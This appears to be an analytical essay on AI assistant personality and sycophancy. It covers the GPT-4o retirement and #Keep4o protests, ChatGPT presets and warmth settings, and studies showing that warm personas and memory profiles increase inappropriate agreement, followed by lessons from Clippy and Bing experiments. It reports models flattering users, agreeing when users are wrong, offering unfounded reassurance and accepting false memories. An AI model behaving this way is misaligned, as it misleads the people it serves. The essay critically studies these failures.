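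Users also lost their choice of model. Willison (2025) pointed out that the older models vanished without a notice period once an account got GPT-5, and that old GPT-4o chats opened in the new model. ChatGPT was now supposed to switch automatically to slower reasoning when a question needed it, but this feature broke on the first day. In a post that Willison quoted, Sam Altman said the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Many users therefore first compared GPT-5 with the older models while it was malfunctioning.

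### From removal to retirement

Users filled the r/ChatGPT forum with complaints almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some could no longer work the way they had, or suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to cheaper models. Others felt they had lost someone. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human.

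Altman relented the next day, promising on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch how much they used it. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes him admitting that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". By 12 August, every paying user had GPT-4o in the menu again.

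Altman also promised a warmer GPT-5 that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", in a post quoted by TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* (2025). Altman conceded in the brackets that some users didn't find GPT-4o annoying. The warmer version, with phrases like "Good question", arrived on 15 August. Free users also got it, but they didn't get GPT-4o back.

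Paying users soon found that choosing GPT-4o didn't guarantee an answer from it. In September OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked, and Nick Turley confirmed that this could happen in the middle of a chat. In October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, and started sending these conversations there instead, so someone who had chosen GPT-4o for emotional support could get a reply from the model they were avoiding. OpenAI had worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts, and reported that it cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

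Wu quotes a November 2025 post in which roon, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called the old model, GPT-4o, "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for. Users got fifteen days' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice" the previous August. Low usage may not have been the only reason for the retirement, as Small (2026) reports that OpenAI was facing several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o. Small also reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model.

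### How many people still wanted GPT-4o

Estimates of how many people the 0.1% represents differ because OpenAI didn't say what it was a percentage of. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculated about 100,000 people from an estimated 100 million daily users.

That estimate of daily users is too low. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and each of them opens ChatGPT on at least one day of the week, so the average day must have at least 900 million ÷ 7, or about 129 million, users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of daily users, that is a minimum of about 129,000 people. If it meant 0.1% of all weekly users, it is 900,000.

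Either way, most users in the denominator were on the free plan and couldn't choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had about 59 million paying users at the time, including business seats, so between 0.2% and 1.5% of paying users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Someone who used it only once a week would be missing from most days' counts.

Users who could choose GPT-4o had to find it in a menu, and most people never change a default. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4o as the default and put GPT-5 in the menu, the percentages would have been very different even if users' tastes were the same. Rerouting sensitive conversations also removed one of the main reasons for choosing GPT-4o, and the percentages excluded people who had given up on ChatGPT by January.

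Still, some of OpenAI's explanation is probably right. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were warmer than the original GPT-5, and some of GPT-4o's admirers must have found them good enough. Some of the 0.1% wanted GPT-4o for creative work rather than for its warmth, and others may have left an old setting alone. The figure is a fair measure of how many people went out of their way to use GPT-4o, but we can't infer much from it about how many would have preferred its manner if it had been as easy to get as the newer models.

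### What the protesters had lost

Users campaigned to save GPT-4o under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the campaign's first nine days. Two researchers read all of them and marked those that expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and those that described depending on it for work. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to sort them by the reasons users gave.

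*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared 150 English and Japanese posts about the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) covers a forum for general discussion of ChatGPT and identified 1,332 posts complaining about GPT-5, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations.

| Posts | Emotional attachment | Work, habits or shared history |
|---|---|---|
| Lai: 1,482 posts with #Keep4o | 27% | 13% |
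| Wu: 22,879 #Keep4o posts that gave a reason | 37% | 11% |
| *The GPT-4o Shock*: 76 English posts | 38% | 7% |
| *The GPT-4o Shock*: 74 Japanese posts | 78% | 4% |
| *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*: 1,332 complaints | 30% | not comparable |

The studies use different categories, so the columns are only roughly comparable. But in every sample that recorded both, people mentioned attachment more often than lost habits. The gap between the English and Japanese posts suggests that we can learn little about users elsewhere from the American experiments on sycophancy.

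The hashtag #Keep4o naturally attracts people who love GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that research on companion apps gives grounds for interpreting #Keep4o as grief over an attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. That may be true of the hashtag's most devoted posters, but it leaves out much of the wider protest in August. On r/ChatGPT, about 70% of the complaints showed no sign of emotional engagement, and 370 posts were about missing conversations, a problem unrelated to tone.

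Attachment and work were also hard to separate in individual users. In Wu's data, 63% of the posts that valued GPT-4o's personalised help and shared history also cited trust or a relationship. One person Lai quotes had used GPT-4o as a "partner" in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow to that business.

Research on companion apps shows attachment more clearly, because people use those apps for little else. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role play, and Lai cites a case study in which users experienced the change as their companion's death. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the same update and found that users who felt they no longer had the same companion mourned the original and valued the new version less. Several #Keep4o posters wrote about losing GPT-4o in similar terms. One had named the assistant Rui and insisted that without GPT-4o "he's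 not Rui".

If this is what people had lost, making GPT-5 friendlier could not have fully satisfied them. The protest continued after the warmer update of 15 August, and Wu found that posting peaked in February 2026 rather than when the model was first removed. That could mean that warmth without flattery wasn't enough, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues would suggest. It could equally mean that the update was too slight, since OpenAI described the difference as subtle. Or people may have wanted a particular companion, such as Rui, and no update would have satisfied them.

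Soon after GPT-5's launch, an anonymous developer put up a website that showed visitors pairs of unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 and asked which they preferred. Without labels, visitors couldn't choose an answer out of loyalty to a model. A slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. These people chose to take the test and publish their results, so the split can't be generalised to all ChatGPT users. The site also used short, plain answers to stock questions, which leave out most of what an attached user values, including months of shared history. At most, the test suggests that some people who thought they disliked GPT-5's answers would not have objected to them without the label.

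Some of the anger was about change itself, and users can evidently miss a model for reasons other than flattery. Platformer compares ChatGPT to Google Docs, whose team members said they released new features slowly because users hate change. OpenAI had planned to retire ChatGPT's older voice mode in September 2025 but kept it available after hearing that it was "special to some folks". People also missed o3, a model built for hard reasoning problems, and earlier that August about 200 people had held a funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3.

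Being given no choice seems to have made the backlash worse. Lai found that 27.7% of posts mentioning a loss of choice also made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was 51.6% among posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", though there were only 31 of these. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. Giving users several months' notice might therefore have reduced their outrage but not their sadness.

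### Paying customers on the side of warmth

OpenAI says it brought GPT-4o back in response to feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who wanted more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". They were paying $20 or $200 a month, so users don't divide neatly into paying critics of flattery and free users who enjoy it.

People who pay for higher limits aren't necessarily power users, since someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours every night has as much reason to pay as a programmer does. GPT-4o seems to have attracted more people who use ChatGPT this way, or led existing users to start. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* found that among posts about ChatGPT's positive effects, the share about mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o's release to 41% afterwards, while the share about productivity stayed at about 23%.

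OpenAI hasn't said how free users felt about GPT-5, and it had more reason to listen to paying subscribers, who could cancel. We also don't know how many Plus and Pro subscribers were glad when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

### Many complaints and no count of cancellations

Many users said they would leave. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported on the first reversal, and TechRadar found users again talking about cancelling after the January notice. But neither OpenAI nor any outside researcher seems to have published a count of cancellations for either period. Card data like the data Egan and colleagues used could show whether more subscribers than usual stopped paying in August 2025 or February 2026.

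ChatGPT did not see a mass departure, since it grew from about 700 million weekly users at the launch to 900 million when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. But growth that large could easily hide the loss of everyone who cared about GPT-4o. Based on the two head counts above, if all of them had been on the $20 plan and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost between $2.6 million and $18 million a month.

Protesters rarely discussed going elsewhere. Alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret, while 28% of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said nothing else was equivalent. Lai also found few stories of moving to a rival, and explains this with Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, sometimes tried to recreate their companion on another service. Someone who believes that Rui exists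 only in GPT-4o can't do that and can only complain.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is biased because people who had already moved to Claude or Gemini had little reason to keep posting under #Keep4o. Few of them would appear in the hashtag even if many had switched.

Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a few users who remained OpenAI customers but built their own versions of GPT-4o through the API, where the company still sold access to it. According to Wu, however, on 17 February OpenAI removed the API model that tracked ChatGPT's latest GPT-4o. The most recent fixed version still on offer dated from November 2024, so users could no longer get the 2025 personality through the API either.

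OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 within about a day, before most monthly subscriptions had come up for renewal. It could see how many people had clicked "cancel", but it can't have known how many would actually leave, so public complaints probably played a large part in the decision. Six months later there were more #Keep4o posts than ever, but OpenAI went ahead with the removal. By then it had usage figures to cite, warmer models to offer, and lawsuits to worry about. Users who only needed time to rebuild a workflow had also had six months to do it, which left a narrower group to object. Wu's 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten each.

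The episode shows that the people most attached to GPT-4o cared a great deal about losing it, but not how high their *c* was.

### The default's tone after GPT-4o

OpenAI kept adjusting the default throughout this period and afterwards. The table gives the main changes to everyday conversation as OpenAI described them.

| Date | Model | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer and more familiar |
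| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | More conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More direct, with fewer follow-up questions and emojis |
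| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Adapts more when users push back |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 | More focused answers |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 | New visual and interactive formats, with no change of tone announced |

In January 2026, OpenAI rewrote its system prompt to make the default more conversational. Nineteen days later, in February, it updated the model to be more measured. OpenAI may have gone too far with the first change and corrected it with the second. It may also have wanted more chat in casual exchanges and more restraint in serious ones, since both announcements promised a tone better suited to the context. It published no test results with either announcement. The February update was badly timed for GPT-4o's remaining users, who had to move to the more restrained model three days later.

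From March onwards, most of the changes removed irritations that programmers and people seeking company probably dislike equally, such as needless caveats and excessive bullet points. OpenAI also cut back the teasers, which invite the user to send another message, though a company that wanted only to maximise use would have had a reason to keep them.

The June update is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that when users push back on an answer, the model should adapt instead of repeating its original approach. This helps when the user has clarified what they meant, but it could also make the model give way when the user is wrong, which is the failure that Naveed and Fain measured. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that the Model Spec had clearer guidance on handling false or unsupported premises, which should make the model less likely to give way. Only the first change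 in the table came with a statement about sycophancy tests, so the public record shows how OpenAI wanted the default to sound but not whether it became more or less willing to agree with people.

With GPT-6, ChatGPT's default model now depends on the user's plan. People on the Free and Go plans get GPT-6 Luna, while those on Plus and more expensive plans get GPT-6 Sol. Parakhin had thought a second, franker model would be too expensive to maintain. OpenAI maintains two models anyway and could give each a different tone, but it has not announced any such difference.

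## Letting users choose: presets, settings and separate products

OpenAI has mostly let users choose their assistant's personality, though it could give its two default models different ones. If a programmer who hates compliments and a person who wants company can each set the tone, one default no longer has to suit both.

### From menus to memory

The simplest choice is a preset, which adds instructions to the system prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes the prompt for a preset called Nerdy, in which the company instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". OpenAI also trained the model with a reward signal that favoured answers in the Nerdy style.

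ChatGPT had four presets (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd) before OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the new model was warmer by default, and Listener became Friendly and Robot became Efficient. OpenAI also added Professional, Candid and Quirky, making eight styles including the default.

In an essay that accompanied the launch, Simo wrote that OpenAI's research had found that many people prefer "simple, guided control" to a long list of settings, while power users want to control the details. For power users, OpenAI improved custom instructions, which a user writes once and ChatGPT follows in every conversation. Earlier models often strayed from these instructions. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user tells GPT-5 to always respond with six words, then asks where to travel. GPT-5 gives a six-word answer but continues for another paragraph, while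 GPT-5.1 stops after six words.

The next month OpenAI added settings that fall between a menu of presets and a blank text box. Users can ask ChatGPT for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates the settings to 19 December 2025. In an example from OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the answer to a request for interview tips includes "You've got this" when warmth is turned up, and starts with researching the company when it is turned down.

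These layers can conflict. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious replies, may override the preset. Presets change only the conversation around the code or emails that people ask for, not the code or emails themselves. If a user requests a maze game, the Candid preset opens with "Nice, let's build one", while Efficient skips the introduction. Efficient may be enough for a programmer whose main complaint is the chatter.

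ChatGPT also adapts without the user opening the settings. It draws on what it remembers about them, and it can offer to update their preferences when they ask for a certain tone in a chat. Simo wants the tone to change with the subject too, and writes that people who need both empathy and directness "don't want different personas or split personalities".

At least some people do want several personas. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) had participants build their own supportive chatbots with a tool. They made 118 personas, about five each on average and as many as 13. The tool invited them to experiment, so this doesn't show what ChatGPT's users would do unprompted. But all the participants were looking for emotional support, and Simo's account suggests that a single empathetic tone would be enough for that.

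Another problem with letting the tone follow the subject is that an assistant may become warmer on subjects such as breakups, where models already tend to take the user's side. Anthropic found that Claude was more sycophantic about relationships than in personal guidance as a whole.

A company can also build separate products. In September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding that wasn't available in ChatGPT. In principle, programmers' preferences could then shape one model and other users' preferences another. But in February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex combined the training methods for Codex and GPT-5, and a month later GPT-5.4 put coding and general reasoning in a single model. When two products share a model, most of the difference in their personalities has to come from their instructions.

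### What other companies offer

Anthropic is moving away from menus of preset styles. It used to offer three, which its *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* lists as Formal, Concise and Explanatory, and users could create others by uploading writing samples. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* says the three presets will disappear. Custom styles become "skills", which users must enable and then call up by typing a command. Users can instead describe the tone they want in their general instructions for Claude.

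If Simo is right that most people prefer guided choices, Anthropic's new arrangement suits power users better than mainstream ones. But little has changed for people who disagree about how warm an assistant should be, because none of the three old styles was warm.

Google relies on written instructions too, but makes them easier to create. When a user of Gemini in Google's office apps says something like "From now on, always use short sentences", Google saves it as a lasting instruction, with a limit of 1,000. Users can check under an answer whether Gemini applied their instructions, which helps when they can't tell why its tone has changed. In September 2026, Google extended the saved instructions across its office apps, including Sheets, Slides and Gmail (Google, 2026). People who want a separate character can build a Gem, a version of Gemini with its own name and instructions (Google,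 *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps*).

Meta can draw on more than what users write in the settings. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that the Meta AI app tailors its answers using people's activity on Facebook and Instagram. xAI has sold ready-made characters. In July 2025 it added animated companions to Grok, including a flirtatious one called Ani. A person who opens Ani has chosen the assistant's personality more deliberately than someone whose Instagram history affects Meta AI's replies.

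### Who changes the settings

The only public usage figure for a preset comes from OpenAI's investigation into why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to the Nerdy preset, which produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

If Nerdy's users sent as many messages as the average user, its 2.5% share would have meant more than 22 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. People who change settings probably send more messages than average, so the real number is likely to be lower. OpenAI hasn't published figures for the other presets, the warmth setting or custom instructions. We also don't know whether people who chose Nerdy wanted less flattery, more fun or simply a change.

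OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5. As with GPT-4o, users can choose a personality only as long as the company offers it.

Presets could even make the default warmer. In the earlier example, a company with 90 mainstream users and 10 power users did best with a warmth of 0.39, because the power users paid well and could leave. Suppose it adds an Efficient preset, and eight of the power users switch to it. They no longer have a reason to leave over the default, so the power users' weight in the formula falls from 10 to 2:

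best default = (4.5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / (4.5 + 2) ≈ 0.62

The eight power users who changed their settings get what they want, and mainstream users get a default closer to their taste. The two power users who never opened the settings are worse off. If the extra warmth makes the assistant agree with people more, mainstream users will also be misled more often. The customers most likely to object will no longer be using the default, so A/B tests of it will not include them.

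This depends on how many critics switch, which only the companies can measure. Some critics, like Luca, change the settings, and others, like Claire, put up with the praise.

### When a style changes the answer

A preset would work well if it changed only the style. OpenAI says that presets don't alter what ChatGPT can do or its safety rules, but nobody seems to have published sycophancy scores for each preset. The best evidence comes from researchers who gave models personalities in a similar way.

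Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. The soft-sycophantic version, the closest to a warm preset, gave fewer correct answers under pressure than the model with no special instructions.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 small open models and found that giving them an agreeable persona generally made them more likely to validate opinions. The effect was much larger in Llama 3.1 8B than in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and for some models an explicit persona reduced sycophancy compared with a generic prompt. The paper recommends adding a line such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy" to agreeable personas, which would cost a company almost nothing.

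Training a model for a personality can cause the same trouble less visibly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They didn't mention sycophancy, but the rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

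The researchers then trained a small Llama model with the rules for each of 20 values, and with rules for each value's opposite. They measured inappropriate agreement, which is when a model endorses a claim it should correct or qualify. The rate averaged 39.9% after training for the values and 36.9% after training for their opposites. The largest gap was six points, for supportiveness. They had picked these values because they expected them to cause problems, and 20 values picked at random had mixed effects. Still, a company that rewards a "friendly" manner has to check what its graders mean by "friendly".

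A company that offers a personality preset also has to check whether the preset's style spreads to other answers. OpenAI applied the reward for its Nerdy personality only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt as in answers with it. OpenAI thinks it later reused some of those answers as training examples, which strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins often in Codex, a separate product, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them.

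A stray mention of goblins does little harm, but a tendency to agree with users could spread in the same way. If the training reward for a warm preset also favoured answers that took the user's side, people who had never selected that preset could end up with a more sycophantic default. There is no evidence that this has happened at OpenAI. Sycophancy would also be much harder to spot than mentions of goblins, which anyone can find by counting how often the word appears.

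### What a profile does

Memory changes the answers more clearly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people, inviting agreement, and gave them to 14 models, varying the material that came before each message. The answers changed most when a profile of the person came directly before the message.

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
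|---|---|
| The person's profile | +7.0 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.5 |
| The profile, then a long series of maths, science and coding questions | +2.4 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Someone else's profile | little change |
| Only the maths, science and coding questions | −1.5 |

The technical questions slightly reduced agreement, so a programmer who discusses only code may get a franker assistant than someone who confides in it, even if both choose the same preset.

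All 14 models agreed more when they had the right profile, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Models differed just as widely in the MIT study of people's everyday conversations, in which Jain and colleagues asked five models for advice on disputes where the user was at fault. A memory profile raised the share of answers that found no fault with the user by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1, the model OpenAI launched with the new presets.

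That study had only 38 participants, all American students. The prompt that supplied their profiles also told the models to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the personal details. The Meta researchers' result for someone else's profile suggests the details matter too. Neither study covers the models that companies sell now, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 show that a model can use a profile without becoming much more agreeable.

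Memory can also add a kind of sycophancy that a model without memory can hardly show. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant goes along with a "memory" that isn't in its records, such as a conversation that never took place. Turning down the assistant's warmth wouldn't fix this, because the problem is what it accepts as true.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out users' profiles when a question calls for correction. Companies have reasons to hesitate, since many of ChatGPT's paying subscribers value its memory, and that memory makes it harder for users to leave.

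The Meta study also offers evidence about who is likely to suffer from a validating assistant. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 14.0% of the messages that signalled the most openness to disagreement and 34.2% of those that signalled the least. If the people least open to disagreement are also the ones who turn the warmth up, the setting will add to the inappropriate agreement they already get.

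That last step is a guess, because no company has published who chooses which style. ChatGPT's warmest preset, Friendly, isn't designed to flatter, either. OpenAI says its answers bring out trade-offs and likely outcomes. People who want unconditional agreement would have to ask for it in custom instructions. Models have become better at following those, and an assistant that can remember for months not to praise a user can also remember to always take the user's side.

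### How far users may go

OpenAI's Model Spec lets both style and honesty vary, but it sets a stricter condition for changing honesty. The Spec ranks instructions at five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Tone is a guideline, the lowest level, so ChatGPT can adjust it in response to hints, for example by joking with a user who jokes. Truthfulness is at the user level. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override it, so that honesty doesn't "quietly drift based on vibes".

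OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) puts the rule against sycophancy at the same level and also forbids white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. ChatGPT may be gentle, but answering "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" breaks the rule, because it can't know that and the user hasn't asked it to pretend.

A user can ask ChatGPT to pretend, and can presumably also ask for undeserved praise of their novel. But no user can switch off the root-level rule on real-world ties, which bars ChatGPT from entering into a relationship that undermines someone's ability or desire to have human relationships, even if they want it to.

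OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity". This should cover presets, since OpenAI writes their prompts. But the promise doesn't cover unintended side effects, which are the main danger if making an assistant warmer also tends to make it agree with users more.

An example OpenAI published to advertise GPT-5.1 shows how easily a warmer tone can lead to unfounded reassurance. A user who spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 replies that "most people probably didn't think that". GPT-5.1 replies "no, they didn't" and adds that most people would have crumbled a bit. The second answer is more comforting, but the model has no information about what the colleagues thought or how most people would have coped. This seems no different from promising a user that their girlfriend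 will forgive them.

One advertisement can't show how often GPT-5.1 does this. OpenAI also describes the Spec as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of its models' behavior. But OpenAI chose this exchange to show off the new tone, so it seems the company either didn't notice the extra certainty or didn't mind it.

### The case for letting adults decide

Simo's essay warns against taking personalisation too far. Simo writes that someone who could edit their husband's traits might make him always agree, which would be a bad idea because the best people in our lives also challenge us. Simo says where to draw the line is one of the central questions OpenAI debates, but doesn't answer it.

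The reader who values ChatGPT as a friend at 3am argues, in a comment under the essay, that adults should draw the line for themselves. They say the friendship has strengthened their human relationships, because it meets needs that other people find hard to meet and so leaves them with more patience for those people. They complain that OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations kept interfering, and warn that if careful companies refuse to provide this kind of companionship, less scrupulous ones will.

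The research gives only a weak reason to doubt this account. The affirming assistant in the three-week experiment left its users slightly less satisfied with their social lives, but a small average difference is weak evidence about any one person.

OpenAI makes a broader argument for autonomy, saying that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company with more than a billion users should be reluctant to decide how much comfort each of them should want. People also choose flattering friends, partisan newspapers and gentle doctors, and hardly anyone thinks a company should stop them.

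Settings also have an advantage over ratings because users choose them before they know what the assistant will say. A thumbs-down may only be a reaction to bad news, but a user who selects Candid has already decided how they want to hear it.

Some evidence suggests that people's choices depend on the circumstances in which they make them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied cases where a user made an invalid claim about morals or another person. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers to their own questions, tended to prefer the more agreeable answer, by a margin of 23 percentage points. Annotators from five countries, working on a project about diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The two groups also differed in other ways, so their different roles may explain only part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests a drawback to ChatGPT's offers to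 change a user's preferences mid-conversation, when the user may be upset and want an ally.

Autonomy is a weaker argument for letting users choose an assistant's personality when their choice harms other people. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people whose assistant had supported them were less likely to apologise to the person they had quarrelled with, who had no say in the assistant's settings.

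The argument also depends on people knowing what they are choosing. Someone who writes "tell me it's good even if it isn't" does know, but someone who sets the warmth to More has asked for a kinder tone, and the menu doesn't show whether the answers also become less accurate. OpenAI already has a sycophancy test and has compared results for free and paying users, so it could test every preset and warmth level and publish the scores beside the options.

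## What earlier consumer software shows

Like AI companies, makers of other consumer software have had to please beginners and experts with one product and have relied on tests that misled them. Some later published results from tests that ran for months or years. No AI company seems to have published such results for an assistant's personality.

### A helper for beginners

In the mid-1990s, Microsoft worried about new customers for Office. Early adopters loved its power, but newcomers felt overwhelmed. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office, recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that people got things done by finding a colleague who had mastered the software. Customers wrote in to ask for features Office already had.

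Microsoft included the Office Assistant in Office 97. It was an animated character that appeared as a paper clip unless the user chose another, and most people came to call it Clippy. It accepted questions in ordinary language, tried to infer the user's goal from recent actions, and displayed routine messages such as the reminder to save a file.

The team began testing the idea in early 1994 and ran more usability research on it than on any earlier feature, including some sessions in Japan and Europe. According to Sinofsky, test users praised it more often than most people today would believe. Technical users were much less happy with it. Some wanted to turn it off immediately, while others said it wasn't for them but might help less technical people. Microsoft added settings to turn it off, which Sinofsky calls a very difficult decision.

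Reviewers panned the Assistant. Microsoft improved it for the next release, then turned it off by default in Office XP. The company promoted Office XP with an anti-Clippy website, which Computerwoche, a German trade publication, says received some 22 million page views. But when Microsoft was preparing Office 12, Sinofsky wrote in the company blog post *More about learning from the past* that people still sent letters saying they loved "the little guy".

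This only partly supports the usual account of power users and mainstream users. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published figures on who turned the Assistant off, and the fan letters don't show how many beginners liked it. People may also have objected to the interruptions more than to the friendliness. Sinofsky thinks the worst mistake was having the Assistant pop up whenever someone typed "Dear" and a name, to say that they seemed to be writing a letter. Anyone who accepted its help got a very complicated series of options. A beginner could find that as irritating as an expert would.

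Complaints about an AI assistant's manner may be similar, since wordiness frustrated more people than sycophancy did in the survey by Awan and colleagues.

Apple gave its expert users a more serious grievance in June 2011, when it released Final Cut Pro X, a rebuilt version of its video-editing program. It was cheaper and simpler than Final Cut Pro 7, but it couldn't open projects made in the old version and lacked features that professionals relied on, such as multicamera editing. Apple also stopped selling the old version. Professional editors protested, and rival companies offered them discounts to switch. Within months Apple resumed limited sales of the old version, and it restored many of the missing features in updates.

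An off switch could satisfy Clippy's critics, but it would not have helped these editors, who had lost tools they needed. Similarly, a setting that removes an assistant's compliments could satisfy power users who dislike them, if the compliments are only a matter of style. But if training the model to be warm also made it less accurate, those users are closer to the editors' position, because the setting may not restore the accuracy.

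### Worse results and better figures

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that these users each made over 10% more distinct searches and brought in over 30% more revenue. They searched again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now more relevant than the search results.

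Bing's executives judged its progress by revenue and by its share of all searches, so on both measures the bug was a great success. To explain what had gone wrong, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of searches into three factors:

searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session

The company decides how many users are in each group of an A/B test, so that number can't be used to judge a change. More sessions per user is a good sign, because satisfied people come back. Fewer searches per session is also good, provided people find what they were looking for. The bug raised total searches by making each session longer.

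For example, suppose a person has ten sessions a month with two searches in each, or 20 searches. The bug raises this to 2.2 searches per session, or 22 a month. If the person then gets fed up and has only nine sessions, the total drops to 19.8, which is lower than before the bug.

Counting messages to an AI assistant has the same flaw, since someone who has to ask three times sends more messages than someone who gets a good answer the first time. Bing's preferred measure wouldn't have stopped HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, because the people who tested it were more likely to return daily.

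Still, a company need not distrust every surprisingly good result. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later book with the same title as the paper, Kohavi describes a new layout for Bing's ads that raised revenue so much that it set off an automatic alert. The 12% increase was real and worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the layout didn't significantly hurt Bing's main measures of user experience.

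Staff instinct is not a safe replacement for testing either. Kohavi and colleagues say that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they targeted. OpenAI's Model Behavior team was right about HH, but product teams are often wrong about what will help users. Bing could distinguish the bug from the new ad layout because it measured user experience separately from revenue.

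### Effects that take months

A company can also choose a sensible measure but stop the test too early. When Google shows more ads beside its search results, it may earn more at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning. For about three months, one group of users saw a changed set of ads and another saw the usual ones. Then Google showed both groups ads in the same way. If one group still clicked less, the cause had to be what its members had learned in those months.

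The drawback is that nobody sees the result until the three months end. Google therefore also showed the changed ads each day to a new random set of users who normally saw the usual ones. Each day, these newcomers and the long-term group saw the same kind of ads and differed only in what they had seen before. The researchers found that people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, which depended on the quality of the ads. Over two years, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, and reports that this was good for both users and the business.

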